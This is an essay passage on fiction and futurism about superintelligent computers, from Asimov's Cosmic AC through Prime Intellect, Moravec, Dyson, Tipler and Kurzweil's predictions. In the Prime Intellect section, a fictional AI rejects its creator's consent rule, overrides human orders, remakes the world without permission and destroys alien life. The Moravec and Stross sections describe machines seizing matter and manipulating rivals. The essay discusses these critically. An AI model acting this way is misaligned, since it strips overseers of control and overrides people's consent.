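By the fourth scene, human bodies lie in suspension on their planets while their minds roam between the galaxies. One mind, Zee Prime, learns that the original sun is now a white dwarf. He gets the usual reply about entropy and unhappily starts to collect hydrogen for a small star of his own. Later, all human minds have merged into one, called Man, which still has a trillion trillion trillion bodies. Man can make new stars by crashing white dwarfs together, but gets only one for every thousand it destroys. When Man asks whether the problem might be insoluble, the Cosmic AC replies that no problem is insoluble in all conceivable circumstances.

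The stars go out. One by one the minds fuse with AC, and each body loses its mental identity "in a manner that was somehow not a loss but a gain". The last of them asks the question once more before it fuses. AC has no more data to collect, but it still has to relate all the data in every possible way. When it has done so, it knows how to reverse entropy. Nobody is left to tell, so it answers by demonstration and says, "LET THERE BE LIGHT!"

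#### From a building to hyperspace

The computer leaves the physical world in stages. Multivac has miles of casing and fills underground chambers. Its successors grow until they cover a hundred square miles each, then shrink to fit into a spaceship. The Galactic AC is a thousand feet across. The Universal AC appears as a globe two feet wide, but most of it is in hyperspace, the realm outside ordinary space through which the ships travel. The Cosmic AC is entirely outside space and is made of something that is neither matter nor energy.

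The plot requires AC to keep working after the universe has run down, because only then does it have its final data. An ordinary computer uses energy and gives off waste heat, so it would stop soon after the last star died, before it could answer the question. Asimov therefore exempts AC from the second law of thermodynamics, without explaining what it runs on. Physicists such as Freeman Dyson and Frank Tipler later asked whether a computation could continue forever inside the universe.

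Asimov also leaves out AC's method of reversing entropy, much as Lem leaves out Honest Annie's thoughts. AC never considers the answer that it cannot be done, which Lupov gave at the start and most physicists would give now. Its reply of "insufficient data" leaves open the hope of reversing entropy for ten trillion years.

The Universal AC develops by recursive self-improvement. Each machine gathers data for a million years or more, then designs and builds its successor. Asimov published the story nine years before Good's chapter on the ultraintelligent machine, but each generation takes so long that the process hardly amounts to an intelligence explosion. Asimov's machines also meet Good's condition by remaining docile to the end, and nobody in the story has to work out how to keep them that way.

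### The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect

Williams took a docile machine and asked what it would do with unlimited power. His programmer, Lawrence, builds a series of talking computers that obey the Three Laws of Robotics, which Asimov had invented for his robot stories:

1. A robot may not harm a human being or, through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm.
2. A robot must obey human beings, except where this would conflict with the First Law.
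3. A robot must protect its own existence, except where this would conflict with the other two laws.

Lawrence relies on the laws to keep his machines out of weapons, and at first this works well. After a gunman opens fire in a television studio, the newest machine, Prime Intellect, refuses to make any more live appearances with Lawrence, even when he threatens to order it to. Lawrence is annoyed but proud. He later realizes that the military staged the attack to test the First Law.

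#### How it gains control of matter

A company called ChipTec has built Prime Intellect from processors that exploit the "Correlation Effect", a loophole in quantum mechanics that lets them exchange signals instantly over short distances. When ChipTec threatens to close the project because the machine will not kill, Prime Intellect looks for a use of the effect that might save Lawrence's job and its own existence. Lawrence shows it the company's classified test data. In less than a minute it works out a new physics in which the effect has unlimited range and can also move matter. Its own chips can produce the necessary patterns, so it needs no other equipment. It lifts a briefcase off a table, then teleports an angry military adviser out of the room.

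Such powers are possible only in a universe designed to allow them. In *Technical Background*, Williams explained that he had assumed the universe itself was a big computer. In another essay, *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, he conceded that even a very intelligent machine cannot exploit physical effects that do not exist. He expected a real singularity to level off well below Prime Intellect's abilities, with machines that still make mistakes.

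Lawrence sees the danger and tries to add three rules forbidding Prime Intellect to alter a person without permission, read people's minds to predict their actions, or use technology to change a person's surroundings without permission. The system accepts the first two but rejects the third because it conflicts with the First Law. Prime Intellect has found a hospital less than two kilometres away, where Caroline Hubert, who is 106 and full of tumours, is dying of a morphine overdose. It restarts her heart and removes the morphine, then the cancer. The rule against altering people does not prevent this, presumably because letting her die would be a worse violation.

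Caroline is still frail, and Prime Intellect lacks the computing power to find out why. It copies its own circuits into a silicon crystal, which in about twenty minutes gives it an extension nearly ten times as powerful as itself. It then uses the extension to read a medical encyclopaedia and learns that Caroline is simply old, and that everyone on Earth will die of the same thing unless somebody prevents it.

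#### Why it rewrites the world

The rest follows from the First Law's ban on allowing harm "through inaction". This requires little of a weak machine, but the duty grows with the machine's power, and a machine that can prevent any injury must prevent them all. The jacket copy of *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* makes the related point that Lawrence had not realized how much harm his creation could perceive. The Second Law does not make the machine obey an order to leave people alone, because obeying would let some of them die.

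Prime Intellect needs an enormous amount of computation to guard everyone at every moment, and ordinary matter is a wasteful way to store a world. A stone contains countless particles whose exact positions no one will ever notice. In what the characters call the Change, Prime Intellect replaces the physical universe with a record of only the properties that matter to people. It simplifies human bodies in the same way, but not human thinking. This frees enough capacity to watch over everyone and grant nearly every wish. The new world is called Cyberspace.

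Williams blamed both Lawrence and his design. The Three Laws do not distinguish a passing task from a machine's reason for existing, and Williams thought that a machine with godlike power needs an ethical system of its own. Lawrence could have tried to stop Prime Intellect with the circuit breakers in the basement, but he could not bring himself to kill something he loved.

#### What immortality does to people

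About six centuries later, nobody can die permanently. Caroline, young again and the thirty-seventh oldest person alive, is the champion of the Death Jockeys, who compete to die in the most painful and elaborate ways. Each player signs a contract that forbids Prime Intellect from helping until the instant of death, when it restores them. Caroline uses one of these contracts to trick an old enemy into torturing herself into psychosis. Prime Intellect permits this because it interprets the First Law as allowing harm that a person has accepted.

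Williams explained the misery by saying that happiness is a state, whereas life is a process. He had known card counters so good at blackjack that, after the excitement of the first million, winning tens of thousands of dollars an hour bored them. In the novel, Lawrence cannot repair his computer, and Fred, who wants to kill people, cannot. Others rewire themselves for constant pleasure, and Williams implied that they no longer exist in any meaningful sense.

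Blackjack is a poor model for eternity because a player can master it completely. Mathematics, music and friendship may not run out in the same way. The novel also follows only a few people out of trillions, and those few have unusual desires. Williams also had a more general argument, close to Vinge's worry about minds that live for thousands of years, that a person who keeps growing forever must eventually run out of room. He thought a stable immortal life would need some way of shrinking again, such as gradual forgetting, which people would dislike.

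#### The ending

Caroline learns that Prime Intellect has destroyed distant alien life because it might one day threaten humanity. After a long journey she finds Lawrence, who has no real control over the machine, and together they work out how to force it to undo the Change. They wake up naked and young on an Earth without other people or human artifacts. They have children and try to restart the human race. Lawrence dies after 42 years and Caroline after 73, having told the story to her eldest daughter and sworn her to secrecy.

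Williams left open whether any of this is real. He suggested that Prime Intellect may have staged the empty Earth because it had learned that what people ask for is not always what they need. In *So what happend to the Transmigration?*, he explained that a sequel he planned would have begun with everybody waking up in Cyberspace. He ends his essay on the singularity by quoting AC's command from Asimov's story. Both that story and Williams's novel can be read as creation myths in which the computer came before the world we know.

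### Consent and loss

Futurists such as Ray Kurzweil expect people to merge with machines by choice. Asimov's people come closer to choosing than Williams's do. They give up their bodies and then their individuality over ages, and nobody forces them, though no scene shows anyone deciding. The last mind pauses before it fuses, but its only alternative is to die with the last star. Prime Intellect changes everyone at once and refuses a rule about consent. If the empty Earth is real, Caroline and Lawrence likewise ended the lives of trillions of people without asking any of them.

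Williams's story preserves individuals, yet it is the unhappy one. Its people keep their names, memories and grudges, and still want things that a perfectly safe world cannot give them. Asimov's people dissolve into AC, so nobody is left to be bored, and AC still has a problem to solve. Only the narrator claims that they lost nothing, and by saying "somehow" he admits that he cannot explain it. A little later he says there was "now no man" to hear the answer. If the human minds had survived inside AC as people, they would have learned the answer when it did.

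People understand very little of Asimov's computer. Even in 2061 no single person has a firm grasp of Multivac's circuits, and Man cannot comprehend what the Cosmic AC is made of. This troubles nobody, because the machine remains helpful. Prime Intellect's aims, which matter most, are easier to understand. Lawrence can examine its vast table of associations only one entry at a time, but it sends out human-looking copies of itself to explain what it is trying to do. He knows exactly why it rejected his third rule, but he cannot change its mind.

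### Is it still the same person?

Whether absorption kills people depends on what makes someone the same person over time. The question also arises for uploading, which means copying or transferring a human mind into a computer.

On the psychological-continuity view, which descends from John Locke, a person continues to exist as long as a chain of memories, intentions and character traits connects their earlier and later selves. The links need only overlap. A woman of eighty may remember nothing of being five, but she remembers being forty, and at forty she still remembered being five. Most versions also require the right kind of cause, so a stranger who had the same memories by chance would not count as the same person. If a careful scan is the right kind of cause, a person can survive uploading, because nothing in the chain depends on what the brain is made of.

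One objection is that a computer can load the same record twice. The philosopher Bernard Williams raised this problem of duplication in *Personal Identity and Individuation* (1956–57), without mentioning computers. He imagined a man named Charles who wakes up with the character and apparent memories of Guy Fawkes. If the same thing happened to his brother Robert, they could not both be Fawkes, since they would then be one man in two places. There is no reason to choose one over the other, so neither is Fawkes. But who Charles is should not depend on what happens to his brother, so Charles would not be Fawkes even if Robert had not changed. Williams concluded that a person cannot continue without the same body.

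If that is correct, everybody died in the Change, when Prime Intellect replaced every human body with a record. It would have broken the First Law without noticing. Defenders of psychological continuity can answer that a person survives as long as only one later person is psychologically continuous with them. On this view, the people in Cyberspace survived the Change. But strangely, whether someone who steps out of a scanner is the original person or a newcomer may then depend on whether a technician in another building has pressed the button twice, making a second copy.

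Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), accepted that identity can depend on such trivial facts and concluded that identity cannot be what matters. He imagined a surgeon who transplants the two halves of a man's brain into two bodies, on the assumption that each half can carry his whole psychology. If only one half survived, the man would survive, much as people have survived the loss of half a brain. If both survive, there are two people, who cannot both be identical to him. Yet each is related to him exactly as a sole survivor would have been, so it would be odd to count the operation as a failure because both halves survived. Parfit argued that people should care about this psychological relation, whatever causes it. On his view, a man who understands this before the operation can stop asking which of the two he will be.

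David Lewis disagreed in *Survival and Identity* (1976), a response to Parfit's earlier work. He argued that a person who divides was two people all along, who shared a body until the operation, so identity can still matter. In *The Self and the Future* (1970), Bernard Williams imagined being told that he would be tortured tomorrow, but that his memories would first be replaced with another person's. Most people would still be afraid, even though their psychological continuity would be broken. Parfit's argument answers the objection from copies, but it does little to remove that fear.

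One episode in *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* reads almost like a test of these views. Caroline has rabies, and the machine takes 56 hours to determine that it cannot repair her nervous system. It then backtracks and puts her together again. The narrator says that she had been dead in the meantime and that nobody else in Cyberspace ever had been. For Parfit, it would matter little whether the restored woman is strictly the same Caroline, because she has almost everything worth having in survival, apart from any memories lost in the backtracking.

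Asimov's fusion is a harder case. Parfit thought that merging with another person need not be as bad as death, because what matters in survival comes in degrees. Shared aims would survive, while conflicting ones would weaken or cancel out. But Man has a trillion trillion trillion bodies, and if each person had an equal say in the final mind, no one's character would noticeably affect it. AC might remember every detail of Zee Prime's life without sharing his wish to build a small star.

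## The universe turned into a computer: Moravec, Dyson and Tipler

Asimov's last computer runs outside the universe, where it needs no energy. Three scientists proposed something similar within the laws of physics. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1992) argued that ordinary competition would turn all reachable matter into computers. The physicists Freeman Dyson and Frank Tipler looked for ways to keep a computer thinking forever, Dyson in a universe that keeps getting colder and Tipler in one that collapses.

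### Competition for matter

Moravec's argument begins with robots, because machines cope with space better than bodies adapted to Earth. As the robots become more intelligent, their organizations spread outward and rework whatever they occupy. At first an organization can grow by claiming new territory. But as the settled region expands, a smaller share of it lies at the frontier, and most organizations end up with neighbours on every side. They can then grow only by getting more out of the matter and space they already hold.

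In *Bodies, Robots, Minds*, Moravec (1995) described the contest between such neighbours as "a battle of wits". One that knows more physics may take another's space by force or threat, while one that understands minds better may offer useful information slanted to make the recipient serve its own purposes. The more powerful mind almost always wins, so each has to rebuild its body into smaller and faster computing elements or be eaten. Computation replaces physical activity, first in the crowded interior and finally at the frontier, and the whole becomes a bubble of "Mind" that expands at nearly the speed of light. Ray Kurzweil later described six epochs, the last of which is a universe saturated with intelligence.

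Moravec also estimated how much such a computer could hold. He put a human brain at less than 10¹⁵ bits (a 1 followed by 15 zeros) and allowed a thousand times as much for a body and its surroundings, which makes 10¹⁸ bits per person and 10²⁴ for a city of a million. If every hundred atoms stored one bit, the solar system's 10⁵⁶ atoms would hold 10³⁰ such cities. At that density, ten billion people with their surroundings would fit into about 20 tonnes of carbon. For the visible universe he gave 10⁵¹ cities, though multiplying his own figures gives 10⁵². He considered a hundred atoms per bit cautious because a calculation by the physicist Jacob Bekenstein allows roughly a million bits in one hydrogen atom.

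A human mind could move into this world by uploading, which Moravec called downloading, but it would do badly there. He compared such a mind to a deep-sea diver among acrobatic dolphins. It would need a simulated body, because people deprived of all sensation begin to hallucinate, and it would need to see data as books and accounts as gold coins. These simulations use up memory and processing time, which every inhabitant has to earn. To stay solvent, the newcomer first drops the details of its simulated body that it never notices, then buys better mental parts from the AIs until it has become an AI itself.

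All this assumes that nobody can stop the contest. In Moravec's 1995 version, people on Earth do stop it for a while. They tax robot companies to pay for their own retirement, build something like Asimov's Three Laws into corporate software, and require anyone who wants to grow far beyond human limits to leave the planet. But these laws don't bind the emigrants' descendants, whose cyberspace eventually absorbs Earth along with the robots that defend it. If a single power controlled the solar system before the contest began, it could enforce the rules everywhere. Moravec also assumed that better thinking wins, but an entity that turned all its matter into processors might lose to a less intelligent neighbour that had kept some for weapons.

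The 1992 essay ends by arguing that minds of this size would occasionally think about the human past in such detail that the people they remembered would be alive in the thought. These replays would far outnumber the original events, so Moravec concluded that the present moment is "almost certainly" one of them. This conclusion weakens the argument that led to it, because he calculated the capacity of cyberspace from the atoms he saw around him. If he was right, those atoms probably belong to a simulation and are weak evidence about the universe that runs it.

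### Accelerando

Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005) follows the same competition from the perspective of the people who lose it. Its nine linked stories cover three generations of the Macx family. Early in the twenty-first century, Manfred Macx gives his inventions away, convinced that scarcity is about to end. By the 2070s, when his grandson Sirhan is eighteen, machines are taking apart Mercury, Venus, Mars and the Moon and turning them into computronium, which is matter arranged to compute as much as physics allows. A review on the website Fourmilab also includes the surrounding free energy in the definition, because matter needs power to compute.

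The density of information in the novel approaches one bit per atom, a hundred times Moravec's cautious figure. The finished structure will be a Matrioshka brain, a set of computing shells around the sun named after Russian nesting dolls. Jupiter has to be left for later because, Stross writes, even the sun's whole output would need centuries to lift the planet's mass into orbit. A rough calculation supports this, since the job takes at least 2 × 10³⁶ joules, or about two centuries of the sun's output.

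Moravec's migrants can at least enter the market and adapt. In Stross's novel, algorithms called Economics 2.0 have replaced capitalism, and money measures originality. Uploaded entrepreneurs copied themselves and ran faster, expecting a boom, but they remained human and the value of their work kept falling. *Pigs in Cyberspace* leaves open the possibility that workers with obsolete skills could live on investments. Stross rules this out, because unaugmented humans cannot even understand how to invest in Economics 2.0. Sirhan compares retraining for it to retraining as a seagull. People who add the necessary extensions lose their continuity of consciousness and become a log of transactions between software agents.

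The literary scholar Marszalski (2021), in *Speculations on the Future of Economic Models*, reads *Accelerando* as a dystopia in which joining the new economy is, from a human point of view, suicidal. A forum post, *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story*, offers the novel as an example for people who expect a balance of power to preserve something like a regular economy. The early chapters support this reading, because change comes gradually and courts begin to recognize the rights of uploads. But a balance among the strongest powers does little for those who have fallen behind them. By the last part, people live as refugees in cities that float in Saturn's atmosphere. Manfred's daughter Amber runs for office, promising to evacuate them before the posthumans of the inner system, whom people call the Vile Offspring, turn everyone into computronium, but she loses the election.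 Stross has since pointed out that most of humanity dies in the background of the story.

Stross differs from Moravec on whether such minds would expand. Moravec had noticed that distances seem to grow as thought speeds up, because light does not speed up with it. He supposed that very fast hardware might fit a subjective year into one second. At that rate, a message from Earth to a machine near the sun takes about 500 subjective years to arrive, and one to the nearest star about 130 million. Moravec still expected minds to rush outward to claim the unclaimed matter at the frontier. Stross's characters conclude that civilizations stay close to their star because connections are fast there. Amber has visited an alien Matrioshka brain whose builders were gone, and she suspects that their own corporations became intelligent and used them up.

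### What a computation costs

Stars eventually burn out, so the future of such minds depends on how little energy a computation can use. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, found a minimum for one kind of operation. Erasing a bit releases heat of at least

E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins and ln 2 is about 0.693.

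The physicist Seth Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) why erasing a bit produces heat. Before the erasure the bit may be 0 or 1, and afterwards it is always 0, so two different states lead to the same one. The underlying laws of physics never merge two states, so the difference must survive somewhere. If it is no longer in the computer's memory, it has gone into the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

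At 300 K, roughly room temperature, erasing one bit takes at least 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At 3 K, close to the temperature of space today, the minimum is a hundredth of that, so one joule can erase up to about 3.5 × 10²² bits instead of 3.5 × 10²⁰. The minimum keeps falling as an expanding universe cools.

Von Neumann had wrongly guessed that every logical operation gives off this much heat. An operation that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0 loses no information, because anyone who sees the output can infer the input, and in principle it need not produce any heat. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed that a computer can carry out every computation with reversible steps of this kind. But such a computer has to store its intermediate results or undo the steps that produced them, rather than simply delete them.

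Lloyd's own result is a limit on computing speed. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change into a clearly different state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, so it can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second. A kilogram of matter has an energy of mc², about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which gives 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Dividing the work among many processors does not raise the total, because each then has less energy and runs more slowly. The same kilogram, packed into a litre, could hold about 10³¹ bits, tens of millions of times as many as if each bit took a hundred atoms.

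Anyone is unlikely to build this machine. To hold that much information, the kilogram would have to be turned into radiation at about 600 million degrees and kept under perfect control. Lloyd did not guarantee that engineers would ever reach the limits. Unlike Landauer's bound, his doesn't require a computer to use up energy, since the energy that makes it fast can stay inside it. His bound therefore limits how fast computronium could compute but doesn't determine how long it could run.

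Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, applied the same reasoning to the whole universe. Every particle registers information and processes it when it interacts with others, so in this sense the universe has always been a computer, and it has performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations. Moravec complained that hardly any of this activity does work that interests anyone.

### Dyson's slow thinkers

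Dyson (1979), in *Time Without End*, assumed that the universe would expand and cool forever. He also assumed that consciousness depends on structure rather than on a particular material, so minds could move from flesh to something that works in the cold.

By Dyson's scaling rule, a mind at half the temperature runs at half the speed and uses a quarter of the power, so each thought takes half as much energy. The mind notices no difference, because its sense of time slows down too. Suppose it uses one unit of energy on its first million thoughts, halves its temperature, uses half a unit on the next million, and continues in this way. It will have infinitely many thoughts without ever using more than two units. Each million takes twice as long as the one before, but Dyson's universe lasts forever.

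However, the mind must also shed its waste heat. As the temperature falls, a body's ability to radiate heat falls faster than the heat its thinking produces, so below a certain temperature a mind that never stopped thinking would overheat. Dyson's solution was hibernation, in which the mind thinks for a while, then switches itself off and keeps radiating, with ever longer sleeps between waking periods. He showed that with a suitable schedule, its waking experience still adds up to an infinite subjective time on a finite supply of energy. A society as complex as present humanity could live forever on about as much energy as the sun gives off in eight hours.

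### The objection from an accelerating universe

In 1998 two teams of astronomers reported that distant supernovae were fainter, and therefore farther away, than they would be if the universe's expansion were slowing down. The expansion is instead speeding up, and physicists call the unknown cause dark energy. The simplest candidate is a cosmological constant, an energy of empty space whose density stays constant as space expands.

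In *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (2000), Krauss and Starkman worked out how a cosmological constant would affect life. The constant places a horizon around every observer, about 18 billion light years away, and nothing beyond it can ever send the observer new information. In a little over two trillion years, everything outside our local supercluster of galaxies will have become undetectable. The horizon also limits Moravec's bubble, because a signal that leaves today can never reach anything now beyond it. This puts about 94 percent of the visible universe, by volume, out of the bubble's reach.

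For Dyson the more serious problem is heat. The horizon gives off extremely faint radiation, which keeps space from ever cooling below about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ K. A mind could run colder only with a refrigerator, which itself uses energy. Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit therefore stops falling at about 2 × 10⁻⁵³ joules, so a finite store of energy allows only a finite number of erasures. If a civilization could convert the sun's entire mass into energy and use it at that temperature, it could erase about 10¹⁰⁰ bits. Dyson estimated from a person's body heat that a human being uses up about 10²³ bits per second. At that rate, ten billion people could live for about 3 × 10⁵⁹ subjective years.

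Krauss and Starkman argued that Dyson's scheme fails even without acceleration, because a hibernating mind needs an alarm clock and every clock eventually fails. This argument is not decisive by itself. If the chance of failure were 1 in 100 for the first sleep, 1 in 200 for the second, 1 in 400 for the third and so on, the total risk over infinitely many sleeps would never exceed 2 percent. But each clock would have to be half as likely to fail as the last, and a civilization with limited matter cannot add spare parts forever.

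They also found that a civilization can collect only a finite amount of energy in any universe that expands forever, even if its mining machines use no energy. Dyson could accept this, since his scheme needs only a finite supply. Reversible computing might reduce the energy needed further, and *The Beginning and the End* (2013) describes a proposal to simulate a new universe on a lump of matter that drifts into ever emptier space. Krauss and Starkman answered that a finite supply of information allows only finitely many different computations, after which the machine must repeat itself, like Vinge's tape loop. They added that a mind that observes anything new has to erase old memories to make room, which again uses the minimum energy that Landauer's principle requires.

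Dyson replied that these objections apply to digital computers. An analog computer works with quantities that vary continuously, such as angles, and he argued that it could keep running on ever smaller amounts of energy. According to *The Beginning and the End*, this preserves the core of his argument, but the scheme still fails if the universe's expansion continues to accelerate. Dyson had acknowledged this by 2004.

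### Tipler's Omega Point

Tipler imagined a mind with limited time and endless energy, the reverse of Dyson's. In *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), he supposed that the universe would one day stop expanding and collapse. In its final moments everything becomes hotter and denser, so each computation takes more energy. But life could steer the collapse so that space shrinks faster in one direction than in others. Machines can draw power from the resulting temperature differences, as a steam engine does, and the available power grows without limit as the end approaches.

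If the universe has an hour left, a sufficiently fast mind can have one thought in the first half hour, another in the next quarter hour, another in the next eighth, and so on. It has infinitely many thoughts before the hour is over and never experiences the end. *The Beginning and the End* quotes David Deutsch, who says that in such models the universe is finite in space and time, but memory, computing steps and usable energy "are all unlimited".

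Tipler called the final state the Omega Point, a term he took from the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, and identified it with God. He expected minds near the end to resurrect the dead by simulating every human who could have lived. Stross makes fun of this in *Accelerando*, in which a Reformed Tiplerite Church of Latter-day Saints wants to carry out this resurrection ahead of time.

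Besides a collapse, the theory requires life to spread through the whole universe and control how it shrinks. Computers must also keep working however hot the universe gets, even at temperatures where no tested theory describes matter or space. Tipler argued that life was bound to succeed because the laws of physics would otherwise be inconsistent, but few physicists accept this. He also predicted that the Higgs boson would have a mass of about 220 gigaelectronvolts, but in 2012 physicists at CERN found it at about 125. After astronomers discovered that the universe's expansion is accelerating, he tried to save the theory by proposing that future life would cancel the acceleration by annihilating ordinary matter for energy. No observation supports this proposal.

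### What dark energy would have to do

*Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009) points out that the fate of intelligence depends crucially on what dark energy is and whether it changes over time, and that life eventually dies out in most of the possible futures. If dark energy is a cosmological constant, Dyson's scheme fails because the universe stops cooling, and Tipler's fails because the universe never collapses.

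For some years the evidence fitted constant dark energy well, but recent measurements have made this less certain. In March 2025 the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument team, which runs a telescope survey in Arizona, reported that its map of more than 14 million galaxies and quasars, combined with other data, fitted weakening dark energy better than constant dark energy. The statistical significance was between 2.8 and 4.2 standard deviations, depending on which supernova catalogue the team used, below the five that physicists usually require before claiming a discovery.

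If dark energy faded away completely, the horizon and its minimum temperature would disappear too. The universe could then keep getting colder, as Dyson's scheme requires, though the objections about clocks and memory would remain. Tipler's scheme would still fail unless dark energy became negative or something else reversed the expansion. In *The Lifespan of our Universe*, Luu, Qiu and Tye (2025) fitted the new data with a model in which dark energy does become negative and the universe collapses in about 20 billion years. That would rule out Dyson's scheme and meet Tipler's first condition, but life would still have to take control of the entire universe before the collapse. Other models fit the same data and never collapse, and we cannot tell which is right from the measurements alone, because they cover only the past.

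Moravec's argument holds in all of these futures because it doesn't depend on computation lasting forever. Competition for matter could play out fully around a single star.

### The transcension hypothesis

In *The Transcension Hypothesis*, the futurist John Smart (2012) proposed that civilizations turn inward instead of expanding. He pointed to a long trend towards processes that do more with less space, time, energy and matter. A gram of human brain, for example, uses about 70,000 times as much power as a gram of the sun, and a gram of computer chip uses even more. Smart expected every sufficiently advanced civilization to follow this trend to its physical limit, in or near something like a black hole, where it would effectively leave the visible universe. This would explain why astronomers have found no signs of other civilizations. Of the ideas in the scientific literature, this is the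 closest to Samantha's departure in *Her*, although Smart specifies where the civilizations go.

The delay that keeps Stross's aliens at home partly supports Smart's view, because a fast mind has good reason to keep its parts close together. But a civilization could still send out simple robots to fetch more matter or guard against rivals. By Moravec's reasoning, a civilization that didn't send them would risk being consumed by a rival that did.

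Smart's explanation of the silent sky also works only if nearly every civilization transcends. If a thousand civilizations turned inward and one sent out self-copying machines, those machines could fill the galaxy. Smart appealed to a developmental law, comparable to the one that takes an embryo to adulthood. Biologists can infer that law because they have watched many embryos develop, but nobody has watched even one civilization reach transcension.

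A black hole also has drawbacks as a place to think. Nothing that crosses its horizon can send a signal back out, and inside the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way, even the longest possible fall would last only about a minute. At Lloyd's limit, a minute is enough for a vast amount of computation, but for the amount to be infinite, the supply of energy inside would have to grow without bound, as in Tipler's collapse. A mind that stayed just outside the horizon could keep in contact with the rest of the universe, but it would have little time to do so, because gravity would slow its clocks and the stars would burn out sooner from its point of view.

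## Humans merging with machines: Kurzweil's six epochs

Moravec thought that people who moved into cyberspace would have to trade away their human parts until they became AIs. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who later joined Google, describes much the same change as a triumph for humanity. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) predicted that people would merge with their machines by the middle of the century, and he called the book "the story of the destiny of the human-machine civilization". In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he kept his two main dates, 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity.

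### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's central idea is a feedback loop. In *What's Your Law?* (2004), he explained that each stage of an evolutionary process supplies the tools for the next, so the process speeds up. For example, engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's. Kurzweil calls this the law of accelerating returns and applies it to biology as well as technology.

In 2005 Kurzweil estimated that the rate of "paradigm shift", the replacement of one basic technical method with another, doubled every ten years, while the power of information technology doubled about every year. This faster rate was itself rising, because cheaper computers sell better and bring in more money for research.

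Kurzweil concluded from the ten-year doubling in the rate of progress that the twenty-first century would see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. One can reproduce this figure by counting every year of a decade at the rate reached by the decade's end. The first decade then counts as 20 years, the second as 40 and the tenth as 10,240, for a total of 20,460. If the rate rises smoothly instead, the total is about 14,800. Nobody can say which total is closer to the truth, since progress in general has no unit of measurement.

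Kurzweil thinks people overlook exponential growth because any short piece of the curve looks straight. He gives the example of a man who goes on holiday when lily pads cover less than 1 percent of his lake. After seven doublings, the pads have covered the whole lake and killed his fish.

Kurzweil accepts that no single technology grows exponentially forever. Each starts slowly, improves quickly and then levels off, which gives an S-shaped curve. When vacuum tubes stopped getting better, engineers turned to transistors. Fisher and Severini describe his overall picture as a "cascade of S-curves", each steeper than the one before.

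The feedback loop is a good reason to expect some acceleration, but it does not determine the doubling time or guarantee a successor for every technology that levels off. Aircraft engineers have had ever better computers since the 1960s, yet airliners still fly at about the same speed. Kurzweil generalized his law from the cases in which a successor arrived.

An exponential curve also never reaches infinity at a finite date, as Kurzweil himself says. He expects growth rates in the 2040s to be finite but so steep that they look vertical to anyone with an unenhanced brain, so his singularity depends partly on the observer.

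### The six epochs

Kurzweil extends the law to the whole history of the universe, which he divides into six epochs according to where information is stored:

1. **Physics and chemistry.** Atoms form after the Big Bang and hold information in their structure.
2. **Biology.** Carbon compounds begin to copy themselves, and DNA keeps a record of what has worked.
3. **Brains.** Animals recognize patterns, and humans eventually make abstract models of the world.
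4. **Technology.** Humans put information into the design of hardware and software.
5. **The merger of technology and human intelligence.** The singularity begins here.
6. **The universe wakes up.** Intelligence spreads out from Earth and reorganizes matter and energy for computing.

Each epoch uses the methods of the one before it to create something new. DNA produced brains, for example, and brains produced technology. But the sequence follows only the branch of evolution that led to humans. Bacteria have flourished for more than three billion years without developing brains.

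Kurzweil admits that the speed of light may slow the sixth epoch, and hopes that a future civilization will find a way around it. Otherwise, the horizon Krauss and Starkman described will keep most of the visible universe out of reach.

### How the merger would work

Kurzweil expects engineers to build nanobots, robots a few millionths of a metre across, and send billions of them into the brain's capillaries. There they would exchange signals with neurons, create virtual reality from inside the nervous system and add to the brain's thinking. He also expects machines to make thinking faster, since an electronic signal travels about three million times as fast as a nerve impulse.

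The biological part of the mind stays the same size while the machine part grows. If implants start with a thousandth of the brain's capacity and double every year, they match the brain after ten years, reach a thousand times its capacity after twenty, and a billion times after forty. Kurzweil expects most people to convert gradually in this way, but even if the change is gradual, it is unclear whether the merged mind is still the same person.

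The merger is also Kurzweil's answer to Vinge's opaque wall. He intersperses his arguments with conversations among invented and historical characters. Molly, a woman of 2004, worries that George, a machine of 2048, will keep her happy but uninformed. George replies that she will be able to understand what he is doing if she really wants to, but this turns out to require that she be enhanced first. Unlike the machines in *Golem XIV* and *Her*, which leave people behind, Kurzweil's offer to take people along, though anyone who declines will understand George no better than Theodore understood Samantha.

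Kurzweil insists that "future machines will be human, even if they are not biological", meaning that they will descend from human civilization and carry it on. Moravec used the same idea when he called robots the children of our minds, and both men could be describing the same events. If the machine part of a mind is a billion times as large as the brain, the word "human" describes the mind's ancestry much more than how it thinks.

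### How the predictions stand in 2026

Some of Kurzweil's claims include a date and an outcome that can be checked. His hardware predictions depend on his estimate that the brain can perform 10¹⁶ calculations per second.

| Prediction in *The Singularity Is Near* | Due | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A supercomputer with the capacity of the brain | about 2010 | Japan's K computer reached 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2011 |
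| The same capacity for $1,000 | about 2020 | Missed |
| A detailed understanding of every brain region | about 2025 | Missed |
| A computer that passes the Turing test | end of 2029 | Chatbots have passed short versions |
| Devices that make almost any product from cheap raw materials | 2020s | None exists |
| The singularity | 2045 | No agreed test |

How far the $1,000 prediction has missed depends on what counts as a calculation. Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card, released in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999, performs about 10¹⁴ ordinary 32-bit operations per second. That is 5 × 10¹³ per $1,000, or about 1/200 of Kurzweil's figure. Nvidia's most generous count, which uses 4-bit numbers and skips many zeros, gives about 1/6 of Kurzweil's figure per $1,000.

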